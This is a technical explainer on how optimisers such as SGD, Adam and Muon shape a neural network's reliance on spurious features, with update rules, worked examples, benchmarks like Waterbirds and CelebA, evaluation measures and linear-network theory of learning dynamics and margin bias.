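# How the choice of optimiser affects a neural network's reliance on spurious correlations

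## Spurious features, the optimisers and the measures of reliance

A neural network learns to classify by making many small changes to its weights, the numbers that govern its computation, until its answers match the labels on a set of training examples. Several properties of the examples may correlate with the labels in that set, but some of these correlations do not hold elsewhere. A network that relies on these spurious correlations looks accurate in training but fails in use. The optimiser, the rule that computes the weight changes, affects how heavily the network relies on them.

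Waterbirds, a dataset in which the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, is the standard case. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds have an ocean or lake background, and 95% of the landbirds have a forest background. A network that used only the background would get 95% of the training pictures right.

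In Waterbirds, the bird is the core feature, a property of the input that determines the label in both training and deployment. The background is a spurious feature, which correlates with the label in the training data but not in testing or deployment. Each combination of a label and a spurious attribute forms a group, so Waterbirds has four. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023) lists their sizes in the training set: 3,498 landbirds on land, 1,057 waterbirds on water, 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land.

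Sagawa and colleagues' ordinary network classified 97.3% of the test pictures correctly on average, but only 60.0% of those in its worst group, waterbirds on land. The average barely reflects this failure because it weights each group by its share of the training data. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of that data, so a 40% error rate on them lowers the average by less than half a point. A user who often photographs waterbirds on land would see errors much more often than the average indicates. Out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is accuracy on data from a different distribution than the training data, and one way to measure it is to use a set of pictures with as many waterbirds on land as on water.

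Three kinds of optimiser appear in this literature: stochastic gradient descent (SGD), adaptive methods such as Adam, and spectral methods such as Muon. Published results on them conflict. Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *The Rich and the Simple* that networks trained with Adam relied less on spurious features than networks trained with SGD. But Naganuma, Ahuja and colleagues (2022) found in *Empirical Study on Optimizer Selection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* that adaptive methods did worse than non-adaptive ones on shifted data in 10 of 12 tasks. In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) found that either SGD or Muon could do better, depending on how bright they made one spurious pixel.

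### The update rules

Let $w_t$ be the vector of all the weights after step $t$. Let $g_t$ be the gradient, the vector of slopes of the loss (a smooth measure of the training error) with respect to each weight, computed on a small random batch of examples. Plain SGD takes a step against the gradient:

$$w_t = w_{t-1} - \eta\, g_t$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the length of the step. Momentum replaces the latest gradient with a running sum $b_t$ of past ones, in which older gradients fade by a factor $\mu$ at every step (0.9 is a common value):

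$$b_t = \mu\, b_{t-1} + g_t, \qquad w_t = w_{t-1} - \eta\, b_t$$

Both versions keep the proportions of the gradient, so if the slope in one weight stays ten times as large as in another, the first weight moves ten times as far.

Adam removes most of that difference. It keeps two running averages for each weight, $m_t$ of the gradient and $v_t$ of the squared gradient, and divides one by the square root of the other. All operations act on each entry separately:

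$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\, g_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\, g_t^2$$

$$\hat m_t = \frac{m_t}{1-\beta_1^t}, \qquad \hat v_t = \frac{v_t}{1-\beta_2^t}, \qquad w_t = w_{t-1} - \eta\, \frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t + \epsilon}}$$

The constants $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$, usually 0.9 and 0.999, set how quickly past gradients lose weight in each average. Both averages start at zero, so they are too small at first, and dividing them by $1-\beta_1^t$ and $1-\beta_2^t$ corrects this. The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. RMSProp, an older adaptive method, also divides by a running root mean square of the gradient, but its basic form divides the raw gradient instead of a running average.

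On the first step, $m_1 = (1-\beta_1)g_1$, so $\hat m_1 = g_1$. In the same way $\hat v_1 = g_1^2$. If $\epsilon$ is negligible, the step is

$$-\eta\,\frac{g_1}{\sqrt{g_1^2}} = -\eta\,\mathrm{sign}(g_1)$$

This is sign descent, in which each weight moves by exactly $\eta$, up or down, whether its slope was 10 or 0.001. Later steps are exact sign descent only if $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ are both zero. With the usual values, Adam stays close to sign descent for a weight whose gradient holds steady. For a weight whose gradient keeps changing sign from batch to batch, $\hat m_t$ averages towards zero while $\hat v_t$ does not, so the step shrinks and sign descent becomes a poor model of Adam. Naganuma and colleagues point out that a very large $\epsilon$ outweighs $\hat v_t$, which gives every weight the same divisor and turns Adam into SGD with momentum. A comparison of Adam with SGD therefore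 depends on $\epsilon$ being small.

Muon works on whole weight matrices. Any matrix $M$ has a singular value decomposition (SVD), $M = U\Sigma V^\top$. The columns of $V$ are perpendicular input directions of unit length, the columns of $U$ are perpendicular output directions of unit length, and $\Sigma$ is a diagonal matrix of singular values, which give how strongly $M$ carries each input direction into its output direction. Let $W_t$ be the weight matrix of one layer and $G_t$ its gradient, now also written as a matrix. Muon accumulates momentum as before, decomposes the result, and throws the singular values away:

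$$B_t = \mu B_{t-1} + G_t = U_t\Sigma_t V_t^\top, \qquad W_t = W_{t-1} - \eta\, U_t V_t^\top$$

Every non-zero singular value of the step is now 1. Theorists analyse a simplified version called spectral descent, which has no momentum and uses an exact SVD.

An exact SVD at every step would cost too much, and the standard algorithms for it run poorly on graphics processors. Muon approximates $U_tV_t^\top$ with Newton-Schulz iterations, which need only matrix multiplication. The procedure first divides $B_t$ by its Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), which brings all the singular values to 1 or below, and then repeats

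$$X_{k+1} = a X_k + b\,(X_kX_k^\top)X_k + c\,(X_kX_k^\top)^2X_k$$

Substituting $X_k = USV^\top$ into the iteration gives $U(aS + bS^3 + cS^5)V^\top$, because $U^\top U$ and $V^\top V$ are both the identity. Each step therefore applies the polynomial $ax + bx^3 + cx^5$ to every singular value and leaves the singular vectors unchanged, without computing a singular value decomposition. The classical choice is $a = \tfrac32$, $b = -\tfrac12$, $c = 0$, which moves every singular value between 0 and 1 towards 1, slowly at first.

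Keller Jordan, who introduced Muon with several colleagues, searched numerically for faster coefficients. The deep-learning library PyTorch uses his values (3.4445, −4.775 and 2.0315, with five iterations) as the defaults in its *Muon*. Amsel, Persson and colleagues (2025) note in *The Polar Express* that this polynomial never converges to the exact answer. Its error levels off at about 0.3 after very few steps, but that seems to be accurate enough for training a network.

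Muon applies only to the two-dimensional weight matrices of hidden layers. PyTorch recommends a standard optimiser such as AdamW (Adam with a separate rule for shrinking the weights) for biases and embeddings. Experimental results attributed to Muon therefore usually come from networks in which Adam trained some of the parameters.

### One gradient under three rules

Take a layer with two inputs and two outputs, and suppose its gradient is

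$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 5.5 & 4.5 \\ 4.5 & 5.5 \end{pmatrix} = 10\begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix} + 1\begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

The right-hand side is the SVD written as a sum. The direction in which the two inputs rise together has singular value 10, and the direction in which one rises as the other falls has singular value 1. Leaving out the minus sign and the learning rate, the optimisers' steps are as follows.

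| Rule | Step | Singular values of the step |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | rows (5.5, 4.5) and (4.5, 5.5) | 10 and 1 |
| Sign descent (simplified Adam) | rows (1, 1) and (1, 1) | 2 and 0 |
| Spectral descent (simplified Muon) | rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1 and 1 |

Suppose the picture's background produces the strong direction and the bird produces the weak one. SGD then moves the weights ten times as far towards using the background as towards using the bird, while spectral descent moves them equally far towards each. Sign descent moves them only towards using the background. The weak direction appears in $G$ only as the difference between 5.5 and 4.5, and taking signs removes that difference because all four entries are positive.

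Adam equalises the sizes of the individual weight changes. Muon equalises the singular values instead, which can leave the individual weight changes unequal. In the example, the two off-diagonal weights do not move at all, even though each has a slope of 4.5. *Delving into Muon and Beyond* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) draws the same distinction between normalising entries and normalising a matrix. It also defines a family of steps $U\Sigma^pV^\top$, where $p = 0$ gives Muon and $p = 1$ gives the original update. At $p = \tfrac12$, the step in the example would have singular values of about 3.2 and 1.

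Whether Adam favours the weak direction depends on how the features lie across the weights. Change the gradient to one with rows (10, 0) and (0, 1). The singular values are still 10 and 1, but each direction now has a weight to itself, and sign descent gives the identity matrix, exactly as spectral descent does. So Adam lifts a weak feature that has its own weights and can wipe out, for that step, a weak feature that shares its weights with a strong one. Spectral descent lifts it in both cases. (Real networks spread features over many weights in ways nobody chooses, which is one reason to be wary of carrying a theorem about sign descent from one dataset to another.)

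Bernstein and Newhouse (2024), in *Old Optimizer, New Norm*, give a tidy account of where the difference comes from. Each rule solves the same problem, to choose the change $\Delta W$ that minimises

$$\langle G, \Delta W\rangle + \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\|\Delta W\|^2$$

where the first term, the sum of the products of matching entries, predicts the change in the loss, and the second penalises large steps with a strength $\lambda$. The rules differ in how they measure a step's size $\|\Delta W\|$. SGD results from the Frobenius norm, sign descent from the size of the largest entry, and spectral descent from the largest singular value. In the example, a limit of 1 on the largest entry lets all four weights move by 1 together, for a predicted fall in the loss of 5.5 + 4.5 + 4.5 + 5.5 = 20. That step has a singular value of 2, so a limit of 1 on the largest singular value forbids it. The best step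 under that limit spreads itself over both directions, for a predicted fall of 10 + 1 = 11.

Muon comes close to spectral descent here. Dividing $G$ by its Frobenius norm, about 10.05, turns the singular values into 0.995 and 0.0995. Five rounds of Jordan's polynomial then take the larger through 0.70, 1.11, 0.72, 1.10 and 0.70, and the smaller through 0.34, 0.99, 0.71, 1.10 and 0.71. The singular values started at a ratio of ten to one and end almost equal, though both are near 0.7 where the exact method would give 1. The classical cubic would bring the smaller value only to about 0.66 in five rounds.

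The approximation multiplies a very small singular value by roughly 3.44 in each round, or by about 485 over five rounds. A direction that starts at a thousandth of the norm ends near 0.47, and one that starts at a ten-thousandth ends near 0.05. In practice, Muon therefore equalises strong and moderately weak features but not very weak ones. The simplified theory does not capture this limit.

This does not establish which feature a trained network uses. The example covers only one step, and the gradient changes after each step. As the errors that one direction can fix disappear, that direction's singular value falls. Treating the directions equally also does not inherently favour the core feature. If the bird were the strong direction and the background the weak one, the same arithmetic would make SGD look better instead of worse.

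### Two senses of simplicity bias

Most explanations of why optimisers differ appeal to simplicity bias, the tendency of training to find simple solutions. Authors use the term for two different claims.

"Simplicity bias" sometimes refers to the order of learning, where a network learns features one at a time and the function it computes becomes more complex in stages. Kalimeris and colleagues reported in 2019 that networks trained with SGD first make predictions much like those of the best linear classifier and only later use more complex features. Dragutinović and colleagues use the term in this sense when they argue that SGD has the bias and Muon lacks it, because Muon learns the features all at once.

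Other work uses the term for the final function, meaning that the fully trained network relies on the simple feature and neglects the others, however long training goes on. Shah and colleagues argued for this in 2020 using synthetic data in which some features were linearly separable (a straight boundary splits the classes) and others were not. Their networks relied on the linearly separable features even where the complex ones predicted the label equally well or slightly better. Vasudeva and colleagues describe both results and note the contrast between them. The network learns the complex features late in the 2019 account but may never learn them in the 2020 one.

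A network can show simplicity bias in the order of learning but not in the final function. It might learn the background first and the bird second, and finish by using both. How much it appears to rely on the background then depends on when training stops. Papers also differ in what they mean by "simple". Shah and colleagues mean a simple boundary between the classes, while in the linear theory that Dragutinović and colleagues start from, the network first learns whatever has the largest singular value. That is closer to feature strength, meaning how large a signal a feature gives the gradient through its size in the input, its frequency and its correlation with the label. A tiny coloured mark in the corner of an image is simple by the first standard and can be weak by the second. Much of the disagreement over SGD concerns cases like this.

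### The benchmarks

Researchers test these ideas on a small stock of datasets, and the same names recur throughout the literature.

Waterbirds has 4,795 training images. Its makers created the images by pasting birds onto backgrounds, so they could put half of each class on land and half on water in the validation and test sets. The test set includes 642 images of waterbirds on land. The original labels contain some errors, and *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) also reports results on a version with corrected labels.

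CelebA is a collection of celebrity portraits, with 162,770 in the training set. The label is whether the person has blond hair, and the spurious attribute is gender. About 24% of the women in the training set are blond, compared with 2% of the men. The smallest group is blond men, with 1,387 training images. The correlation was already present in the photographs and was not created by editing them.

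MultiNLI has 206,175 training pairs of sentences, and the model must decide whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it, or neither. The people who wrote the second sentences often used "no", "never", "nobody" or "nothing" to write contradictions, so a negation word predicts the contradiction label even if the model ignores the first sentence. Dividing each of the three labels by whether negation is present gives six groups. The smallest, entailment with negation, has 1,521 pairs.

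CivilComments is a dataset of reader comments on online articles, and the task is to flag the toxic ones. Toxicity correlates with mentions of demographic identities, such as gender, race or religion, so a classifier can learn to treat the mention of a group as a sign of toxicity.

Each example in the Dominoes dataset, also called MNIST-CIFAR, stacks a handwritten 0 or 1 from MNIST on top of a photograph of a car or truck from CIFAR-10. The vehicle always matches the label. The digit, which is easy to learn, matches it only 95% of the time and is therefore the spurious feature.

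In Colored MNIST, the colour of a handwritten digit predicts its label in training, but the correlation reverses in testing. Naganuma and colleagues single it out among their datasets because a model can reach very high training accuracy from colour alone. Higher accuracy on held-out training data can therefore come with lower accuracy on the test data.

For the Backgrounds Challenge, experimenters train a model on ImageNet, a large collection of ordinary photographs. They then test it on pictures from nine broad classes, replacing the background of each picture with the background of another. They don't plant a correlation in the training data, so the test measures how much the model relies on the backgrounds that objects happen to have in photographs.

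Differences between optimisers are easier to interpret on artificial datasets than on natural ones. In Dominoes, the experimenter knows both features completely and can remove either. In CelebA, "gender" covers hair length, make-up, lighting and anything else that differs between portraits of men and women, so a difference between two optimisers could come from any of them.

### The measures

Worst-group accuracy is a model's accuracy on the group where it performs worst, and is usually the main result reported. It directly measures how badly a model fails that group, but it is less direct evidence of reliance on a spurious feature. In Sagawa and colleagues' experiment, the network classified every training image correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land, but misclassified 40% of the test images of waterbirds on land. A network can fit 56 images by memorising them, so a low score reflects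 both reliance on the background and the difficulty of generalising from so few examples.

The score is also calculated from few images. CelebA's test set has only 180 images of blond men, so each image counts for more than half a percentage point, and an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 3.7 points from sampling alone. A gap of three or four points between two optimisers on CelebA is therefore weak evidence unless it holds over many training runs, and even those runs are tested on the same 180 images. On Waterbirds, which has 642 test images in the group, the standard error is about 2 points. The score also depends on what a group contains. In tests of the hierarchical-ambiguity method, changing the mix of species within Waterbirds' minority group noticeably lowered the scores of most of the methods it was compared with.

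Test sets in which the features conflict measure reliance more directly. Each example pairs a core feature that points to one label with a spurious feature that points to another, and the experimenter records which label the network gives. Dragutinović and colleagues score the same images twice, once against the handwritten digit and once against the different digit that a pixel indicates. No answer can match both, so the two accuracies show which feature the network follows more often and whether it is giving some third answer instead. They don't show how well the network has learned the feature it doesn't follow. If it always follows the background, it may not have learned to recognise birds, or it may recognise them well and give the background slightly more weight.

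Core-only accuracy addresses this by removing the spurious feature. For Dominoes, Vasudeva and colleagues black out the digit and keep the vehicle. High accuracy on these images is good evidence that the network can classify by the core feature alone. Low accuracy is harder to interpret because no training image had a black top half, and the network may be responding to the black area as if it were an unusual digit.

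Decoded accuracy measures what a network has learned about the core feature, whether or not the network uses it. The last layer of a classifier turns the network's internal representation of an image into an answer. The experimenter freezes everything else, retrains only that layer on data in which all the groups are equally large, and tests again. Because the retraining data lacks the correlation, relying on the background no longer helps, and the new layer's accuracy shows how much usable information about the core feature the representation holds. This can be far more than the network uses. On Dominoes, Vasudeva and colleagues' SGD networks had a worst-group accuracy of 0.81% and a decoded accuracy of 71.04%.

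High decoded accuracy therefore doesn't show that the original network is safe to deploy, but it is useful to someone who has balanced data and can retrain a layer. The measure also counts only information that a single linear layer can extract, so it would miss a feature that the network encodes nonlinearly. A variant fits the last layer to the core feature and then separately to the spurious one, to test whether an optimiser has led the network to encode more of the core feature, less of the spurious one, or both.

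OOD accuracy is the least specific of these measures. It doesn't require groups or knowledge of which feature is spurious, so it applies to almost any dataset. That also means it can fall for reasons unrelated to spurious features. For example, a model that has seen only photographs may do badly on sketches because sketches are unfamiliar.

All of these numbers also depend on which of many trained models the experimenter reports. Naganuma and colleagues use both selection by accuracy on held-out data from the training distribution and oracle selection, which uses data from the test distribution to choose the model or the stopping time. The choice of rule can matter greatly on Colored MNIST, where relying on colour raises accuracy on the held-out training data but lowers it on the test data. On Waterbirds, tuning on the standard validation set is a form of oracle selection, because that set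 has the same even mix of backgrounds as the test set. Sagawa and colleagues acknowledge that tuning would be harder and noisier with a validation set as skewed as the training data.

Stopping time alone can change worst-group accuracy by more than the choice of optimiser plausibly could. With the same SGD settings, Sagawa and colleagues' network had a worst-group accuracy of 6.7% on Waterbirds after one pass through the training data and 60.0% after 300. If one optimiser fits the training data faster than another, a difference between them after equal numbers of passes may only reflect that their networks are at different stages of this increase.

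## A linear network that learns two features at different speeds

Linear networks are simple enough that formulas can describe their whole course of training. A linear network only multiplies its input by one weight matrix after another. With two layers it computes $\hat y = W_2W_1x$, which a single matrix could also compute. Training it is still non-linear, because each layer's gradient depends on the other layer's weights. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) derives the course of training under ordinary gradient descent. *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization* (Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues, 2025) does the same for spectral descent.

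### One equation per feature

Let $C$ be the average of $yx^\top$ over the training data, which records how strongly each input goes with each output. Its SVD pairs input patterns with output patterns. Each pair is a feature in this model, and its singular value $s$ is the feature's strength. The exact solution rests on four assumptions:

- The loss is half the squared error.
- The inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance ("whitened").
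- The weights start small, equally large in both layers, and aligned, so that each layer's singular directions already match those of $C$.
- Every step uses the full dataset and is so short that a smooth curve describes the path. This limit is called gradient flow.

Under these assumptions the features do not interact. Each has one number $u$ in the first layer and one number $v$ in the second, and the network's learned strength for that feature is $a = uv$. The feature adds $\tfrac12(s-uv)^2$ to the loss, so gradient flow gives

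$$\frac{du}{dt} = v(s-uv), \qquad \frac{dv}{dt} = u(s-uv)$$

Since $u$ and $v$ start equal, they stay equal, and the product rule gives

$$\frac{da}{dt} = (u^2+v^2)(s-a) = 2a(s-a)$$

The factor $(s-a)$ is the error that remains. The factor $a$ appears because each layer's gradient contains the other layer's weight, so a feature that the network has barely begun to learn also grows slowly. The solution is an S-shaped curve:

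$$a(t) = \frac{s}{1+\left(\frac{s}{a_0}-1\right)e^{-2st}}$$

Here $a_0$ is the starting value and $t$ is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. The network reaches half of $s$ at $t = \ln(s/a_0 - 1)/(2s)$. Apart from the logarithm, the learning time is proportional to $1/s$.

If a strong feature has $s=4$, a weak one has $s=1$, and both start at $a_0=0.001$, the network half-learns the strong feature at $t=1.04$. By then it has learned under 1% of the weak feature, which it half-learns at $t=3.45$.

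That gap depends on the second layer and on the small initial value. A single-layer network with whitened inputs follows $da/dt = s-a$ and learns half of every feature by $t=0.69$, regardless of the feature's strength. With two layers and a larger initial value of $a_0 = 0.1$, the network has learned 22% of the weak feature by the time it has learned half of the strong one.

Whitening also hides part of what makes a feature strong. *Position: Solve Layerwise Linear Models First* (2025) derives the equation for uncorrelated inputs of unequal size, in a network where each input has its own pair of weights:

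$$\frac{da}{dt} = 2\,\mathbb{E}[x^2]\,a(S-a)$$

$S$ is now the weight the trained network should give the input, and $\mathbb{E}[x^2]$ is the input's average squared size. The early growth rate is $2S\,\mathbb{E}[x^2]$, twice the average product of input and label. The weight on a rare or faint input therefore grows slowly, even if its correct value is as large as any other's.

### Plateaus at saddle points

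The loss in the example starts at about 8.5 and falls steeply while the network learns the strong feature. At $t=1.61$ the network has learned 99% of the strong feature and 2.4% of the weak one, and the loss is 0.48. The loss is still 0.41 at $t=2.35$, after which it drops towards zero.

This plateau is caused by a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but the loss is not at a minimum. With the learned strengths written as (strong, weak), the saddle is at (4, 0). There the strong feature has no error left, and the weak feature has no gradient because both of its weights are zero. Any small positive values in those two weights grow, so the network leaves the saddle, but slowly. Two more saddles are at (0, 0), close to where training starts, and at (0, 1). If all the weights start small and equal, training never comes near (0, 1) because the strong feature grows faster.

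With more features there are more plateaus, one before the network learns each feature. Pesme and Flammarion (2023), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Diagonal Linear Networks*, proved that this description becomes exact as the starting weights shrink to zero, for regression with a two-layer diagonal network (one in which each input has its own weight in each layer). In this limit, the weights jump from one saddle to the next, and each saddle is the best fit available to a network that uses only some of the inputs.

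### Spectral descent learns both features at one rate

Under the same alignment, the singular values of the first layer's gradient are $v(s-a)$, one for each feature. Spectral descent replaces every non-zero singular value with 1, which removes both the error and the other layer's weight from the equation. Until a feature reaches its target,

$$\frac{du}{dt} = \frac{dv}{dt} = 1$$

From a start at zero this gives $u = v = \min(t, \sqrt s)$, and so

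$$a(t) = \min(t^2, s)$$

Both features follow the same curve $t^2$ until they reach their targets. Spectral descent therefore finishes learning the weak feature at $t=1$, when the strong one is a quarter learned, and the strong one at $t=2$. Starting at 0.001 instead of zero makes both times about 0.03 earlier. The path has no plateau because a small gradient no longer produces a small step.

| Progress on the strong feature | Gradient flow: time | Gradient flow: weak feature learned | Spectral descent: time | Spectral descent: weak feature learned |
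|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.90 | 0.6% | 1.00 | 100% |
| 50% | 1.04 | 0.8% | 1.41 | 100% |
| 99% | 1.61 | 2.4% | 1.99 | 100% |

The meaningful comparison between the two methods is how much of the weak feature each has learned when it has learned a given amount of the strong one. Their times are not comparable, because a unit of $t$ moves the weights by different amounts under the two rules.

Spectral descent gains its advantage on the weak feature by equalising the directions of the gradient, not just by taking longer steps where the gradient is small. Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues tested this by dividing the whole gradient by its norm, which fixes the step length but preserves the proportions between features. In their simulation of a one-layer model, this normalised gradient descent moved much faster than ordinary gradient descent but followed the same path, so the order of learning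 did not change.

Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues also found that depth narrows the gap between features under spectral descent. A network with $L$ layers finishes learning a feature of strength $s$ at $t = s^{1/L}$, so a four-layer network would finish learning the weak feature at $t = 1$ and the strong one at $t = 1.41$.

The weak feature finishes *first* partly because of whitening, which makes a feature's strength equal to its final weight. For inputs of unequal size, the finishing time under spectral descent depends only on the final weight. Two inputs with the same correct weight of 1 both finish at $t=1$, even if one has four times the average squared size of the other, whereas gradient flow would learn the larger one about four times as fast. This is the basis for the claim that Muon helps with rare classes.

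The alignment assumption looks reasonable for the two-layer linear network but doubtful as a general rule. Saxe and colleagues simulated gradient descent from small random weights and got curves close to the formula, with some delay because the features at first interfere with one another. For spectral descent, Rhee, Simon and Karkada (2026) found in *Muon learns balanced solutions in matrix factorization without slow saddle-to-saddle dynamics* that the weights also align early from a small random start, after which all features grow at one rate. They support this with approximate calculations and simulations, and say they have no rigorous proof. Dragutinović and colleagues argue that early alignment does not happen under spectral descent in a simplified model of attention, the operation that transformers use to combine information from different positions.

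The analysis also assumes very short steps. With a fixed learning rate, spectral descent never settles, because it takes a full-sized step even when the remaining error is tiny. At a learning rate of 0.1, $u$ and $v$ keep jumping back and forth across 1, and the learned strength of the weak feature alternates between two values about 0.2 apart. Dragutinović and colleagues saw such oscillations in simulation, and adding momentum did not remove them. Rhee and colleagues show that shrinking the learning rate geometrically does. Small batches matter more, because their noise can restore the strong-before-weak order under Muon, according to *From Parallel to Sequential* (Jacobs and Burkholz, 2026).

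### Which method relies less on the spurious feature

These equations don't depend on which feature is core. Suppose first that the strong feature is the core one, such as a bird that fills most of the picture, and the weak feature is a faint tint in the background. By $t=1.61$, gradient flow has learned nearly all of the core feature and 2.4% of the spurious one. Spectral descent learns the two features equally until $t=1$, so the spurious feature makes up half of the total learned strength. Its share then falls to a fifth as the core feature continues to grow. At every stage before the end, the spectral network relies more on the tint than the gradient flow network does.

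If the spurious feature is the strong one instead, the same numbers mean that the gradient-flow network has learned the background almost completely and hardly any of the bird. The spectral network has learned all of the bird by the time it has learned a quarter of the background. Spectral descent is therefore clearly the better choice if training stops early.

Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues prove a version of this second case for one-layer networks and data with common and rare classes. If the rarest class is rare enough, its loss is lower under spectral descent until spectral descent has fitted that class, and the advantage grows at least in proportion to time. They extend the idea to spurious correlations by observing that in Colored MNIST, colour dominates the largest components of the data and the digit's shape lies in smaller ones. Dragutinović and colleagues accept the mathematics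 but object to the generalisation. Their objection is correct if we consider only the linear theory, because a dataset can just as well have a dominant core feature, as in their experiment with a faint spurious pixel.

Both cases depend on stopping early. Gradient flow has learned 99% of the weak feature by $t=5.75$, and from then on the two methods give the same network, with strengths 4 and 1. In this model every optimiser eventually learns both features. The model therefore explains differences between optimisers during training, but a difference that persists after long training must come from something the model omits.

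### Where Adam fits

Sign descent, the simplified Adam, has exactly the same dynamics as spectral descent on a diagonal linear network. The gradient for $u$ is $-v(s-uv)$, so while the weights are positive and the feature is below its target, the descent step has a positive sign and $u$ grows at rate 1. The same is true of $v$, so again $a=\min(t^2,s)$. Jacobs and Burkholz explain that the two methods match because, for any diagonal matrix, setting the singular values to 1 is the same as taking the sign of each entry.

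Sign descent therefore also avoids the long wait at saddle points. *Never Saddle for Reparameterized Steepest Descent as Mirror Flow* (Jacobs, Zhou and Burkholz, 2026) uses this to explain why Adam often beats SGD at fine-tuning. Fine-tuning means training an already trained network further, usually with a small learning rate. In the paper's fine-tuning experiments, SGD with a small learning rate stayed stuck near saddles that Adam escaped.

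The equivalence no longer holds once features share weights. Suppose a strong feature has the direction (3, 1) in both the input and the output, and is the only feature with any error left. The gradient is then proportional to the matrix with rows (9, 3) and (3, 1). Spectral descent moves the weights along (3, 1). Sign descent turns all four entries into 1s, so it steps along (1, 1), about 27 degrees away. Part of that step goes in the perpendicular direction, which had no error to correct, so the features no longer evolve separately and the one-line equations above no longer apply. The linear theory therefore gives no reason to expect Adam to behave like Muon in an ordinary network.

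### Competition, non-linearity and classification

The model's most serious omission for spurious correlations is competition between features. Whitened features are uncorrelated, and each explains a part of the output that the other cannot. In Waterbirds, the bird and the background mostly carry the same information about the label, so once a network has learned one, learning the other reduces its error less.

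A small change to the diagonal network shows how much this matters. Let the label be 1 or −1, let the core input equal the label, and let the spurious input be four times the label in every training example. The error is now shared: $r = 1 - a_c - 4a_s$, where $a_c$ and $a_s$ are the learned weights on the core and spurious inputs. Gradient flow gives

$$\frac{da_c}{dt} = 2a_c r, \qquad \frac{da_s}{dt} = 8a_s r$$

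and therefore $a_s/a_0 = (a_c/a_0)^4$. From a start at 0.001, training ends with the core input supplying about 0.4% of the output and the spurious input the other 99.6%. Sign descent raises both weights equally until the error disappears, at $a_c = a_s = 0.2$, so the core input supplies 20%. If the core input is the larger one, it supplies 99.6% under gradient flow and 80% under sign descent.

Here the optimiser changes the final function, and longer training does not help because no error remains to drive further learning. As before, gradient flow concentrates on whichever feature is strong. The 20% would not be enough for the sign-descent network to classify a picture correctly when the two inputs conflict, since the spurious input still outweighs the core one. If the spurious input matched the label in only 95% of examples, the best linear fit to unlimited data would give it no weight,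 and long training would gradually reduce its weight to zero. A finite training set with a large network is closer to the first situation, because many solutions fit the data perfectly.

The linear model also has no non-linear features. Its features differ only in strength, so it cannot represent the difference between a colour and a shape that takes several layers to detect. Saxe and colleagues trained a non-linear network on their task and found learning curves similar to the linear ones, but they warn that this similarity probably depends on the problem.

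Finally, classifiers usually train on cross-entropy, which keeps falling as the network grows more confident in correct answers. Features therefore have no finite target $s$ at which they stop growing, and examples that the network already classifies correctly and confidently contribute almost no gradient. Different optimisers also no longer reach the same solution at the end of training. When Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues trained a linear classifier with cross-entropy, normalised gradient descent, sign descent and spectral descent each approached a different solution. Each solution maximised the margin, the distance from the decision boundary to the closest correctly classified training examples, but the norm that effectively measured this distance depended on the method.

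## A linear classifier with one strong feature and several weak ones

Different optimisers can take even a linear classifier to different solutions, because no finite output minimises cross-entropy. Suppose each example has inputs $x_i$ and a label $y_i$ of 1 or −1, and the classifier predicts the sign of $w\cdot x_i$. Its score on the example, $y_i\,w\cdot x_i$, is positive when the prediction is right. With two classes, cross-entropy is the average of $\log(1+e^{-\text{score}})$. If the data are separable, meaning that some $w$ gives every example a positive score, training can lower this loss forever by making the weights larger. Scaling up all the weights by the same factor doesn't change the predictions, which depend only on the direction of $w$.

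### Margins under three norms

In these terms, the margin is the lowest training score divided by the size of the weights:

$$\frac{\min_i\, y_i\,w\cdot x_i}{\|w\|}$$

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that gradient descent tends to the direction with the largest margin when $\|w\|$ is the Euclidean norm, the square root of the sum of squared weights. After $t$ steps,

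$$w(t) = \hat w\log t + \rho(t), \qquad \hat w = \arg\min_w \|w\|_2^2 \;\text{ subject to }\; y_i\,w\cdot x_i \ge 1 \text{ for all } i$$

where the remainder $\rho(t)$ grows too slowly to affect the final direction. An example with a high score $m$ contributes to the gradient roughly in proportion to $e^{-m}$. As the scores grow, the examples with the lowest scores therefore come to supply almost all of the gradient, and $w$ turns into a weighted sum of those examples. The solution $\hat w$ has exactly this form. Adding momentum led to the same direction in their simulations.

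Adam has a different limit. Zhang, Zou and Cao (2024), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data*, proved that its margin tends to

$$\max_{\|w\|_\infty \le 1}\; \min_i\, y_i\,w\cdot x_i, \qquad \|w\|_\infty = \max_j |w_j|$$

This is the largest margin when the size of $w$ is measured by its largest absolute weight. Raising the other weights to match the largest doesn't increase that size, so a weak input can get as much weight as a strong one. Under the Euclidean norm, every weight adds to the size of $w$, and the best solution gives more weight to the inputs that raise the scores most. The proof assumes full-batch training, a learning rate that shrinks towards zero, $\beta_1\le\beta_2$ and $\epsilon=0$.

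With several classes, the weights form a matrix $W$ with one row per class, and an example's score is the output for the correct class minus the highest other output. Fan, Schmidt and Thrampoulidis proved in *Implicit bias of Normalized Steepest Descent in Multiclass Classification* (2025) that sign descent and Adam maximise the lowest score relative to the largest entry of $W$, while spectral descent maximises it relative to the largest singular value. According to *From Spectral to Frobenius* (2026), the spectral result covers Muon with exact orthogonalisation. The Newton-Schulz iterations used in practice only approximate this orthogonalisation.

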